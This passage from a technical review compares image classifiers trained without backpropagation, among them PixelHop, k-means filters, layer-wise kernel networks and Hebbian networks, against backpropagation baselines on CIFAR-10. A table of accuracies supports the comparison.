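$$S_b\,\mathbf{w} = \lambda\, S_w\,\mathbf{w}$$

So the early stages are label-free in PixelHop but not in the newest related models. The lab says on its pages about the discriminant filters that they improve accuracy, but it gives no numbers there, so we can't tell by how much.

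Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Kuo, went further by updating all of their image classifier's parameters together. The classifier is a soft decision tree, which sends each image down several branches in different proportions, and the joint update happens once the tree's structure is final. The joint update breaks the rule that a stage stays fixed once computed, which removes much of the difference between green learning and joint training.

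### Other ways to get filters

A much simpler design achieved one of the best results on CIFAR-10 with label-free filters. *Feature Engineering is Not Dead* (2025) cites this earlier method, which reached 79.6% with a single layer of filters, three points above the USC group's best ensemble. This method finds the filters by k-means clustering, so each filter is the centre of a group of similar patches. Hirani and Abdulla (2024), in *On filter design in deep convolutional neural network*, explain that such filters detect edges well but recognise objects poorly unless the program first "whitens" the images to remove the correlations between pixels.

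Cluster centres don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more of them than there are numbers in a patch. Hirani and Abdulla describe a related network with 1,600 filters for patches of 6 by 6 pixels, which contain only 108 numbers even in colour. Such a network can therefore have a separate filter for each common pattern, which was the advantage of trained filters over Saab filters. One drawback they note is that many of the centres are shifted copies of one another. *Feature Engineering is Not Dead* itself avoids learned filters and uses hand-designed measurements, such as counts of edge directions, because people can interpret them directly.

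Duan and colleagues give each layer its own target. They replace the usual neuron with a unit that compares the input $x$ with stored training examples $x_n$:

$$f(x) = \sum_n \alpha_n\, e^{-\lVert F(x) - F(x_n) \rVert^2/\sigma^2} + b$$

Here $F$ stands for the layers before this one, and training determines $\alpha_n$ and $b$. With $\sigma = 1$, two images at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.78, and two at a distance of 2 have a similarity of 0.02. The program trains each hidden layer to bring images of the same class closer together and push those of different classes apart, then freezes that layer before training the next.

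Such a network with two hidden layers had an error of 1.47% on MNIST. Comparable ordinary networks trained by backpropagation had errors of 1.58% to 2.05%, and the difference from the best of these is within the margin of error. Duan and colleagues don't claim that training one layer at a time finds better solutions. They value it because a developer can measure how well each layer separates the classes and trace poor performance to a particular layer. These measurements make the network more transparent, but they describe whole layers and don't show what a single unit means.

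The program still adjusts each layer's weights in many small steps, so this method isn't one-pass in Kuo's sense. The evidence from photographs is also weaker than it looks, because for CIFAR-10 Duan and colleagues changed only the output layer of LeNet-5 and trained the earlier layers by backpropagation. The error fell from 36.42% to 35.87%, a difference within the margin of error.

*Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) also avoids backpropagation and reaches 80.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It uses one of a family of learning rules that strengthen connections between units that are active together. Every unit in every layer is assigned to one of the ten classes, so even the first layer uses labels. Training passes over the images 100 times, so, like ordinary training, it is far from a single calculation.

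### How large the gap is

LeNet-5 is a weak baseline for classifying photographs. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026) trained a plain network with six convolutional layers for only ten passes over the data, as a baseline for teaching. It classified 74.77% of the validation images correctly. Guth and colleagues' trained scattering network, which uses fixed wavelets as its spatial filters, reached 92%.

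| How the filters arise | Do labels shape the filters? | Backpropagation? | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components, LeNet-5 layout | No | No | 62% |
| Principal components, PixelHop+ | No | No | 72.7% |
| Principal components, best ensemble | No | No | 76.2% |
| Cluster centres, one layer | No | No | 79.6% |
| Hebbian rule, 100 passes | Yes | No | 80.7% |
| Trained LeNet-5 | Yes | Yes | 68.7% |
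| Trained network with six convolutional layers | Yes | Yes | 74.8% |
| Fixed wavelets, trained mixing of channels | Only the mixing | Yes | 92% |

The rows come from different experiments, so differences of a point or two mean little. But the gap between the best result without backpropagation and the scattering network is more than 11 points. The Forward-Forward method of Tang and colleagues trailed backpropagation by a similar 12 points. The scattering result also suggests that fixed filters aren't the main obstacle to accuracy. Guth and colleagues' wavelets are defined by formulas rather than learned from data, and the network does well because it is trained with backpropagation to combine them.

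A hospital or a bank would want to know whether the gap persists on harder tasks. In 2019, Chen and colleagues listed CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, as future work. Either dataset would require changing at least one part of the later pipeline, the least-squares normal transform, which makes one feature for each way of dividing the classes into two groups. That is 511 features for ten digits but $2^{99} - 1$, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$, for 100 classes. The designers would have to choose a small sample of the divisions and justify their choice.

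The gap is much smaller on some narrower tasks. *GreenPhase*'s F1 scores for picking earthquake waves are within one or two hundredths of a deep network's. For removing noise from low-dose CT scans, Wang and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results with a smaller model. Both tasks rely largely on local information, such as a sudden change in shaking or the surroundings of a pixel, which may suit filters that describe small neighbourhoods. Recognising a cat in any pose, by contrast, requires combining evidence from the whole picture.

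None of the one-pass pipelines described here predicts text, so their accuracy can't be compared with that of a large language model. The problem posed by the number of classes would be far worse in text prediction, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. The language models designed to be readable, including the sparse transformers that need 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation, all learn by backpropagation.
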